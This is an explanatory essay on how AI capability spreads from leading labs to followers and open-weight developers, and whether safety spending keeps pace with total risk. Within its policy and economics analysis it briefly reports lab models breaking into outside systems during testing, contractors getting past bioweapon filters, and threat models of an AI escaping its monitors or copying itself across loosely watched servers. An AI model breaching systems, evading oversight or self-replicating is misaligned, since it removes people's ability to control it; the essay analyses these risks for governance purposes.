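# The spread of AI capability beyond the labs that fund safety work

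## How AI capability spreads and what safety effort consists of

A few rich companies fund most AI safety work. Other developers reach similar capability within months, and many of them publish models that anyone can download. Does total safety effort therefore fall behind the total risk from everyone's models, even if the leading companies raise their safety budgets as fast as their models improve?

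Those companies, in 2026 mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the leading labs. A follower is a developer that reaches a capability, such as finding security flaws in software, some months after a leading lab. The capability lag is the time between the two. Safety effort is the money, staff, computing power and attention that go into reducing harm from AI, whether they come from a lab or from somebody else.

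### Weights and who publishes them

A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots and coding agents, consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The finished weights hold nearly everything the developer paid for in training, and they fit in files that a person can copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in autumn 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, put the files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed. That is far too large for a home computer with a consumer graphics card. Companies, universities and governments can run such a model, and people without the hardware can rent it from firms that host published weights.

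Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. The model runs on the developer's servers, and the weights never leave them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open weights benefit users, who can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a task, and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire.

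Releasing a model's weights is not enough to make it open source. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert, a researcher who builds such models, reserves the term "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the recipe for its data. Outsiders can run and alter these models but cannot rebuild them.

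Followers differ in whether they publish their models' weights. The Chinese companies Z.ai (also called Zhipu), Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, mostly keeps its weights private. It released its flagship model, Grok 4.6, in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). This difference matters for safety because a company that keeps its weights private can still monitor and restrict how people use its model, if it chooses to.

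Companies switch between open and closed releases. Alibaba long kept its largest models closed, then announced in July 2026 that it would publish a 2.4-trillion-parameter one, according to *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), recalls that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Meta argued for openness in 2024 and later backed away from it. Meta has since released Muse Spark Open under its own licence. Which developers lead and which follow also changes. In July 2026, Lambert ranked Moonshot third and Google DeepMind seventh among developers, based on their best public models.

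Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, was the first widely used open-weight language model. Llama 2 and the first model from the French company Mistral followed within the year. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, only months after OpenAI had shown the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several Chinese companies then began releasing their models' weights, and OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Lambert's timeline for 2026 lists Z.ai's GLM-5 in February and GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, and GLM-5.3 in August. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) adds Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November and Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on 1 December.

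### Four routes from leaders to followers

AI capability spreads from the leading labs to others as training gets cheaper, methods become known outside those labs, developers train one model on another's answers, and developers publish model weights. These routes differ widely in cost.

Training AI is getting cheaper partly because of better hardware. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026). The rest of the saving comes from better algorithms and training data, which reduce the amount of computing ("compute") needed for a given result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two examples of falling training costs. Training a program to classify the pictures in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost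 over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, which would be a fall of a little over threefold a year.

Methods spread through papers, gossip, researchers who change employers, and outsiders who infer from public hints what a lab did. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Lambert traces how Gated Delta Networks, a new design for the part of a model that relates words to one another, spread through the open literature. Researchers introduced the design in late 2024, and by mid-2026 Kimi K3 and Alibaba's latest models used related designs.

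Leading labs now publish less about their methods. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. Leading labs also learn from their rivals' papers. A follower that learns a method still has to train a model with it, which may take three months, and the leaders keep advancing during that time. Ho doubts that copied methods could make up for the tenfold shortage of compute that many Chinese and open-weight developers face.

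Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, which cheaply gives it some of the same abilities. A developer sends many problems to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers, often with the reasoning written out, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Ho gives figures for R1 as the teacher and several of Alibaba's Qwen models as students. On AIME, a hard school mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%, while the students scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion, and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Roughly 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of R1's output are enough to train a student this way. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of distilling from its Claude models, and Ho estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens by doing so.

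Ho guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, less than the tenfold reduction many followers need, and reduces it much more for a narrow ability. The larger reduction matters because a dangerous capability may well be narrow. But student models can do well on the tests they trained for and worse elsewhere, and the leading labs can keep their strongest models from the public. Reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to require large-scale trial and error by the student itself. Lambert thinks distillation from American models contributed at most a little to Kimi K3.

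When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without training it. A follower may have spent a hundred million dollars to reach a capability, but everyone else then pays only for storage and for chips to run the model. Developers can publish weights very soon after launching a model. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro as a service in late October 2026 and, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported, had put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by 5 November. Nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would also be able to run it without training it, and Pilz and colleagues count industrial espionage among the ways that capability spreads.

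### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues built a simple model to show why leaders can stay ahead even though falling costs seem to favor followers. They adapted it from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), which dealt with systems that need less data, and replaced data with spending on compute.

Let *i* be the money a developer spends on compute for one training run. Hardware determines how many operations that money buys, *b* = H(*i*). Software determines the performance those operations produce, *p* = A(*b*), where performance is something measurable such as accuracy on a test set. Combining these gives *p* = A(H(*i*)), or *p* = C(*i*) for short. Since hardware and software both improve, C(*i*) is greater next year than this year for any sum *i*.

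Two effects follow from that inequality. The performance effect is that a developer can reach higher performance with the same spending. The access effect is that a given level of performance therefore costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it.

A simple example has three developers with constant budgets: a large investor at the frontier, a mid-sized company, and an individual or small research group. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes some threshold. At time 0, nobody can afford to train such a model. The large investor can at time 1, the company at time 2, and the individual or small group at time 3. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* makes X a dangerous capability and adds a worse one, Y. By the time the company reaches X, the large investor already has Y.

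The model predicts that a dangerous capability appears first at a leading lab and reaches followers later, even if the lab shares nothing. Heim and Pilz call the interval the critical period. During it, defenders can prepare by studying the capability or using it themselves, before it becomes available without safeguards. The period may be too short, or defenders may not use it. Tucker and colleagues had already pointed out that wider access to a capability also means wider access to defences built on it, so the net effect on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. Defence may be harder in biology, where even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design.

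The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that every developer shares in improvements, and that developers can use only what they have trained themselves, but none of these assumptions holds. Epoch AI estimates that training costs at the frontier grow 3.5-fold a year, and leading labs keep methods secret and in some cases design their own chips, all of which widens their lead. Publishing weights narrows it, because anyone who downloads a model with Capability X has that capability the same day, which ends the preparation window for X. The lead also shrinks where performance hits a ceiling, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits, because followers keep improving after the leaders no longer can. Pilz and colleagues add that the gap could narrow because the leading labs put safety ahead of new capability.

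Suppose a leading lab spends $1 billion on the training run that first produces Capability X, and the cost of X then falls threefold a year. X costs about $111 million after two years and $37 million after three. Because of the performance effect, $1 billion after two years buys the lab what would have cost $9 billion at the start. If the lab also raises its spending 3.5-fold a year, it will be spending about $12 billion by then, equivalent to $110 billion at the original efficiency. By the time a follower pays $111 million for X, the leader is already far beyond X.

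*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of software progress close to threefold a year: a halving of the necessary compute every eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and about threefold from *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues. These estimates agree less than they seem to, because Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of running open-weight models, not the cost of training them. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and guesses tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

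| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Cost of X after two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Software alone, low end of Epoch AI's range | $250 million | $125 million |
| 3-fold | The worked case | $111 million | $37 million |
| 4.5-fold | Threefold from software, plus 49% a year from chips | $50 million | $11 million |
| 10-fold | Software alone, Epoch AI's best guess | $10 million | $1 million |

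Some estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the compute needed to match an existing capability might fall sixtyfold each year. At that rate, a billion-dollar training run would cost about $5,000 after three years, an implausible result that is a good reason not to extrapolate the rate that far.

A threefold annual fall in cost is therefore probably a cautious estimate, as the followers' record also suggests. At that rate, a developer with $100 million, a tenth of the lab's budget, would wait about two years for X, or about one year if its own budget grew 3.5-fold annually. But Raschka finds that flagship open-weight models are only two to six months behind at release. Unless the benchmarks overstate the followers' capabilities, faster falls in cost, copied methods and distillation must account for the difference. The cost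 of a final training run also understates the cost of catching up, since MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final runs.

### What safety effort consists of

Money for safety buys four kinds of work, and the spread of capability treats them differently.

Some safety effort goes into research that a lab can publish, such as a better way to train models to refuse dangerous requests or a technique for spotting deception in a model's reasoning. The lab funds the research once, and other developers can then build the results into their own models without repeating it, though nothing obliges them to.

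Every new model needs its own testing. To test hacking ability, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from ones a technical novice could do to ones requiring at least ten years' experience. It also had models attack simulated networks. Attacking one of these networks, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The same tasks can be reused for each model, but findings about GLM-5.2 don't establish what GLM-5.3 can do, so the amount of testing needed grows with the number of developers.

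Whoever hosts a model can monitor requests for signs of misuse, screen them with classifiers (programs that flag dangerous questions and answers), ban abusive accounts, tighten the rules when somebody finds a gap, and withdraw the model altogether. These safeguards all depend on every request passing through machines the host controls.

Society's defences do not depend on AI developers' cooperation. Software companies patch flaws, DNA synthesis firms screen orders, and governments restrict laboratory equipment. Patching a flaw stops attackers from exploiting it whichever AI model they use, including one from a developer that spends nothing on safety.

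A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to enforce its hosted safeguards. It can keep them on its own service, but users can avoid them by running the model elsewhere. Testing becomes less useful after release, because a developer that finds a dangerous capability can no longer withhold the model and can only warn people. Tests of the original model also do not cover versions modified by others. Published research and society's defences remain, and some safety research benefits because it requires access to the weights.

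Safety measures built into a model's weights remain when someone downloads it. Refusal training is one such measure, although AISI describes it as often easy to reverse. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Model files also come with licences. Those of Llama, Muse and MiniMax M3 include acceptable-use policies, whereas DeepSeek's requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Lambert observes that courts have tested few of these terms. In any case, a licence restrains only people who mean to obey it or whom somebody can find and sue.

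## The view that safety effort falls behind total risk

People who expect safety effort to fall behind total risk argue that a leading lab's safety spending mostly makes its own models safer, while other developers soon reach the same capabilities and spend little on safety. Some add that competition pushes the leading labs to promise less on safety than they once did.

### The argument in five steps

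At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. A capability becomes dangerous at a fixed level, however many better models exist.
2. Followers reach that level within months of the leading labs.
3. Followers put little effort into safety.
4. A leading lab's safeguards do not protect anyone from another developer's model.
5. Total risk can therefore rise even while the leading labs' safety budgets grow.

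The leading labs already treat dangerous capability as a fixed level in their safety frameworks, the published rules on which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) traces the main ways a model could cause severe harm and defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum a model would need to do so, regardless of how it ranks against other models. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is AI that could significantly help someone with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make a chemical or biological weapon. A person who needs that help can get it from the twentieth-best model if that model is past the threshold.

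For newly designed weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. It suggests using a world whose best AI models date from 2023 as the baseline, so that a model does not count as less dangerous just because rivals have released better ones. The danger can still change over time, since a hacking skill loses much of its value once software companies have patched the flaws it can find.

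AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The open-weight models also cost less to use. One long attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. AISI tested only hacking and warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities.

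The evidence that followers do little about safety is more indirect. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no safety framework, and saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. But a company can do safety work without publishing a framework, and the reviewers credited Z.ai with some safety research and Alibaba with two safety teams. Four of the followers did not answer the institute's survey (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*), so the reviewers may have missed some of their safety work. Government effort may be just as uneven. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking risk of certain closed models, but it reportedly does not yet cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

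Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk" after SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks it was given. The most capable model need not be the most dangerous, because danger also depends on the safeguards against misuse. Papadatos concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Google accepts much of this reasoning. It calls the safety of frontier models a "global public good" and writes that some of its measures will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

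According to AISI, releasing the weights of a dangerously capable model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A follower that has released such weights and becomes more careful next year can therefore protect only the models it has not yet released.

No single source makes the whole argument. Papadatos and AISI write about open-weight models, and neither compares the world's safety effort with its total risk. The Future of Life Institute grades companies one at a time. Anthropic comes closest, writing that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers, and that if careful ones paused alone, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". But Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", and it has an interest in the conclusion, which it uses to explain why it will promise less than before.

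The argument also shows only that total risk *can* rise. Whether it does depends on how much danger each follower's model adds, and none of these organisations has measured that.

### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how the argument could work. Suppose the leader's models carry a 2% yearly risk of causing a disaster before any safety work, and each of ten followers has models that carry a 0.5% risk. Every $100 million a developer spends on safety in a year halves the risk from its own models and doesn't affect the risk from anyone else's. If developer *i* starts with risk *r* and spends *s* million dollars, its remaining risk is *r* × 2^(−*s*/100), and total risk is roughly the sum of the remaining risks of all eleven developers.

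The leader spends $300 million, which halves its risk three times, from 2% to 0.25%. The followers spend nothing. Somebody then offers another $300 million for safety.

| Safety spending | Leader's risk | Followers' combined risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader $300 million, followers nothing | 0.25% | 5% | 5.25% |
| Leader $600 million, followers nothing | 0.03% | 5% | 5.03% |
| Leader $300 million, followers $30 million each | 0.25% | 4.06% | 4.31% |

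The extra money removes more than four times as much risk if it goes to the followers instead of the leader. The leader's first $100 million removed one percentage point of risk, but its fourth $100 million would remove only an eighth of a point, because so little of its risk is left.

If the leader instead doubles its budget in the same year that an eleventh follower arrives and spends nothing, total risk rises from 5.25% to 5.53%. The new follower adds half a percentage point, twice as much as the leader could remove with unlimited money.

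The leader's spending still matters a great deal, since total risk would rise to 7% if it stopped. Extra spending by the leader achieves little here only because the leader has already paid for the work that helps most.

Adding up the risks slightly overstates the chance of at least one disaster, which would be 5.13% in the starting case if the risks were independent. The result depends more on the example's other assumptions, which are that each follower has a quarter of the leader's initial risk and that nothing the leader learns about safety helps anyone else.

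### Why followers spend less

Thin profit margins are one likely reason the followers don't spend money on safety, even if it would do the most good there. Many firms can host the same published weights, and competition between them pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Safeguards raise that cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models during training, testing and internal use takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A firm that charges $1.10 for a dollar's worth of computing would lose ten cents on each sale if it added a similar overhead. However, the followers' low prices are only weak evidence of thin margins, since their models may also be cheaper to run.

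Free-riding gives followers another reason to spend less on safety. A developer pays the full cost of its safeguards, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Suppose, in the invented example, that a disaster would cost the world $1 trillion and bankrupt the company that caused it. A follower's first $100 million of safety spending lowers its yearly risk by a quarter of a percentage point. That is worth $2.5 billion a year to the world, but only $25 million to the owners of a follower worth $10 billion, who cannot lose more than the whole company. The owners of a leader worth $500 billion have much more to lose, so even its sixth $100 million would save them about $156 million a year. If both companies cared only about their own losses, the leader would spend about $600 million a year and the follower nothing.

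Even a follower that cared about everyone's safety might hesitate to spend its $100 million, because doing so would reduce total risk only from 5.25% to 5%. It can also use the leading labs' published safety research for free.

Company size cannot be the whole explanation, because Alibaba, Amazon and Meta are all worth far more than $10 billion and have all released open-weight models. Government requirements also matter. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. The Future of Life Institute reviewers thought the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

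Some followers reject the idea that safety is mainly the developer's job. Mistral told Axios that the institute's method penalises open models, whose business customers can "build in the specific safety controls their context requires". It added that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Mistral's answer works for customers who want safety controls, such as a bank running a chatbot, but not for a customer who wants to do harm and so will not add them.

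### When profit does encourage safety

Customers do pay for some kinds of safety, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes when they will. In Tsoy's model, one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. An agency's chatbot might give bad legal advice about a cancelled booking and damage the agency's reputation. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

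Tsoy assumes that the cost of accidents to an agency, per unit of sales, is *b*/*N*^β. Here *N* is the effective amount of safety training by the provider and the agency together, *b* is how costly accidents are to the agency, and β is how quickly training reduces them. Each agency tops up the provider's work until *N* reaches a target:

target = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

*A* measures how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs, and λ is the price of one unit of its own safety training. As an invented example, let β be 1 and *bA*/λ be 10,000, which makes the target 100 units. The agency adds 40 units if the provider's training is worth 60 units to it, and none if that training is worth 150.

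Although the agencies bear the cost of accidents, the provider has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model. One round of training also serves every customer. The provider therefore tends to invest more when it has many customers, when accidents cost them a lot, and when it can bargain for a large share of the gain. Because the agencies keep the rest of the gain, the provider may still invest less than would be best for the whole industry.

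Competing agencies each want lower accident costs than their rivals, so together they generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. But fiercer competition also shrinks their profits, which can reduce their total spending on safety.

Tsoy briefly considers an open-weight model whose developer does no extra safety training. In the invented case, an agency that aims for 100 units starts with 1 from the open-weight model and adds 99 itself. It ends up with 50 fewer units than if a closed provider had supplied 150. If the closed provider would have supplied only 60, the agency would have added 40 and still had 100. Switching to an open-weight model therefore reduces safety only in markets where a closed provider would have exceeded the agencies' own target.

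These results weaken the claim that followers have no commercial reason to care about safety. A follower that sells to businesses has good reason to prevent errors that embarrass its customers. But Tsoy leaves catastrophic risk out of the model, and the formula suggests why the profit motive would not address it. When a model helps somebody attack strangers, an ordinary business customer loses nothing, and if *b* is zero, the target is zero too. An attacker would pay to have the safeguards removed.

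Governments could raise *b* by fining companies for accidents. Tsoy finds that higher fines increase safety spending when better training can prevent most accidents, but also reduce profits. Tsoy also finds that very strict safety requirements might drive a provider out of the market. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on.

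Followers also have incentives that aren't commercial, and they do some safety work that no customer has obviously asked for, such as the cut in hacking data that Constantin reported at Moonshot. The argument requires them to do too little of this work, which is compatible with their doing some.

### How competition weakens the leaders' promises

Competition could also stop the leading labs' own safety effort from growing. If one lab pauses to make a model safer and a less careful rival carries on, the lab that paused loses customers and influence, and the dangerous capability appears anyway. Each lab can then decide that a pause is pointless unless the others pause too.

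Anthropic's policy has changed along these lines. The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain capability level. According to Semafor, the company would stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that contains no general commitment to pause unilaterally.

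Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act; the political climate had turned against regulation; and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. To illustrate the last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". An Anthropic executive was blunter in citing competition as one of the reasons, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

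Anthropic's current policy, from July 2026, still contains commitments to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. They cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it matches their level of protection. When a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

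These commitments leave out the situation that matters most here, in which competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments do not cover. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar risks, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors', report what it has done to encourage regulation, and, if the argument plays a major role, get approval from its board and an oversight trust.

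*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, stresses that Anthropic's new policy dropped the company's pause commitment without lowering any existing safeguard. So far, the change affects what Anthropic has promised to do about future models more than what it does about present ones.

A year earlier, OpenAI had written in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism nonetheless.

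Google applies similar reasoning when it decides whether to release a model. It writes that its own release probably adds little risk if other publicly available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI refer to "competitors" and "frontier" developers, who may just be each other, but Google's wording covers any public model. A follower that releases an unprotected model could therefore make it easier for Google to justify releasing one with weaker protection. Google lists this as one of several considerations, along with how well its safeguards work and how often related harm has occurred.

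Meta has also changed its wording. In an earlier version of its framework, Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and no safeguard could reduce the risk enough. The corresponding sentence in the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* refers to a table of measures and no longer mentions stopping. Meta still says there that it would develop or deploy a model that contributes substantially to a catastrophic threat once it has put safeguards in place and validated them.

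The Future of Life Institute reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some by adding conditions about competitors. The reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns, but the companies' own documents confirm the broad pattern.

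Weaker promises do not always lead to weaker conduct. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, without waiting for anyone else, it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It described "great cost and delays" to its research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that contains its clause about rivals.

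This is the best evidence against the claim that no leading lab will slow down alone. But OpenAI acted after one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and after early tests suggested that another, Astra, might have reached its critical threshold for hacking. A lab has less reason to slow down when the harm is still hypothetical and a rival seems ready to take the same risk.

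## The view that the leading labs carry most of the risk

Some people think safety effort should be concentrated at the leading labs because most of the risk is there. They expect the most serious accidents to start at these labs, which encounter new dangers first and run models stronger than anything the public can use. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused some of its training because of what its own unreleased models, not a follower's, had done or might do. The leading labs are also the most likely to build a safe system that could contain other developers' unsafe ones.

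This view is much stronger for loss of control than for misuse. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot stop or correct it. Misuse means that a person uses a model to hurt others, for example by breaking into a hospital's computers.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

A harm has an absolute threshold if it becomes possible at a fixed level of capability, as when a model helps a novice make a known toxin. The threshold is relative if the model must outperform whatever opposes it. Pilz and colleagues cite trading and law as fields where a small lead over rival models might bring disproportionately large rewards.

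The threshold for loss of control is mostly relative. To escape its developer's control, a system would have to get past the staff, the monitoring software and any AI models that help them, and all of these can improve. The threshold for biological misuse is closer to absolute, because people don't become harder to infect as AI gets better. Hacking falls somewhere in between, because software companies patch flaws.

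Suppose leading models gain *g* points of capability a year, followers trail by *f* years, and defences can handle whatever the leading models could do *d* years ago. At time *t*, the leader's model has capability *gt*, a follower's model has *g*(*t* − *f*), and defences can handle capability up to *g*(*t* − *d*). The leader's model therefore exceeds that limit by *gd* points, and the follower's model exceeds it by *g*(*d* − *f*) points.

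In an invented example, the leader's capability grows by 12 points a year, followers lag it by four months and defences lag it by six. The leader's model is then 6 points above the defences, and the followers' models are 2 points above them. If a model needs a margin of 5 points over the defences to escape control, only the leader's model can escape, and ten more followers would not add to the risk. If a model instead needs an absolute capability of 30 points, the leader, starting from zero, gets there after 30 months and the followers after 34, and every additional follower adds some risk from then on.

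### Why the strongest models might matter most

Because of the performance effect, a lab with a large budget keeps reaching capabilities that no other lab has reached. The first lab to reach a capability has to work out what the danger is, how to measure it and what to do about it, possibly while the model is already running on its servers. A follower can read about what went wrong elsewhere and reuse existing tests, so the leader has reason to spend more on safety per model, even if each model ends up equally dangerous.

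Heim and Pilz similarly argue that if the most severe risks come from the most capable models, governments can address those risks "at least for a time" by overseeing the few companies that can afford to train them. But they note that a specialised model for predicting how a virus's proteins interact with its host might help somebody design a weapon while needing little computing power to train, so a small laboratory could be the first to encounter that danger.

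Another argument is that the risk of losing control of AI depends more on the highest capability anyone has reached than on the number of developers at some lower level. A thousand systems that their owners can easily switch off add little to the danger from one that nobody can switch off. If that system took control from people, careful work at every other company would not undo it.

This argument assumes that somebody is watching the weaker systems. An AI agent running on published weights might be able to copy itself from one rented server to another just by finding hosts that do little monitoring. If that is enough to do serious harm, part of the loss-of-control problem depends on a fixed level of capability, not on capability relative to the best defences, and the number of developers who reach that level matters.

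### Models that outsiders cannot use

Public rankings omit some of the models that matter most. One of the models behind the accidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 was an internal research model not intended for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Refusal training and account bans protect the public from other members of the public, but they do little to reduce the risk from a model used by the lab's own researchers or by other copies of itself.

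Labs use such models to build their successors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out how much this speeds up the company's work. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that earlier rate. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

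The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

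Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable if capability spreads easily, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about the most consequential models.

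The speed-up matters because Anthropic's promises about delaying development apply once AI dramatically accelerates the company's research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains the test in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than something else, such as more computing power. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

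METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. It also says those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Unreleased models and relaxed safeguards can also lead to misuse inside a leading lab. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable, which they used for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the model weights.

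### What a lead of a few months is worth

If followers stay four months behind while the rate of progress doubles, that gap would contain as much progress as eight months did at the old rate. At ten times the old rate, it would contain more than three years' worth. How much the leaders' head start matters therefore depends on how fast AI improves over the next few years, and forecasters disagree about that.

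Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

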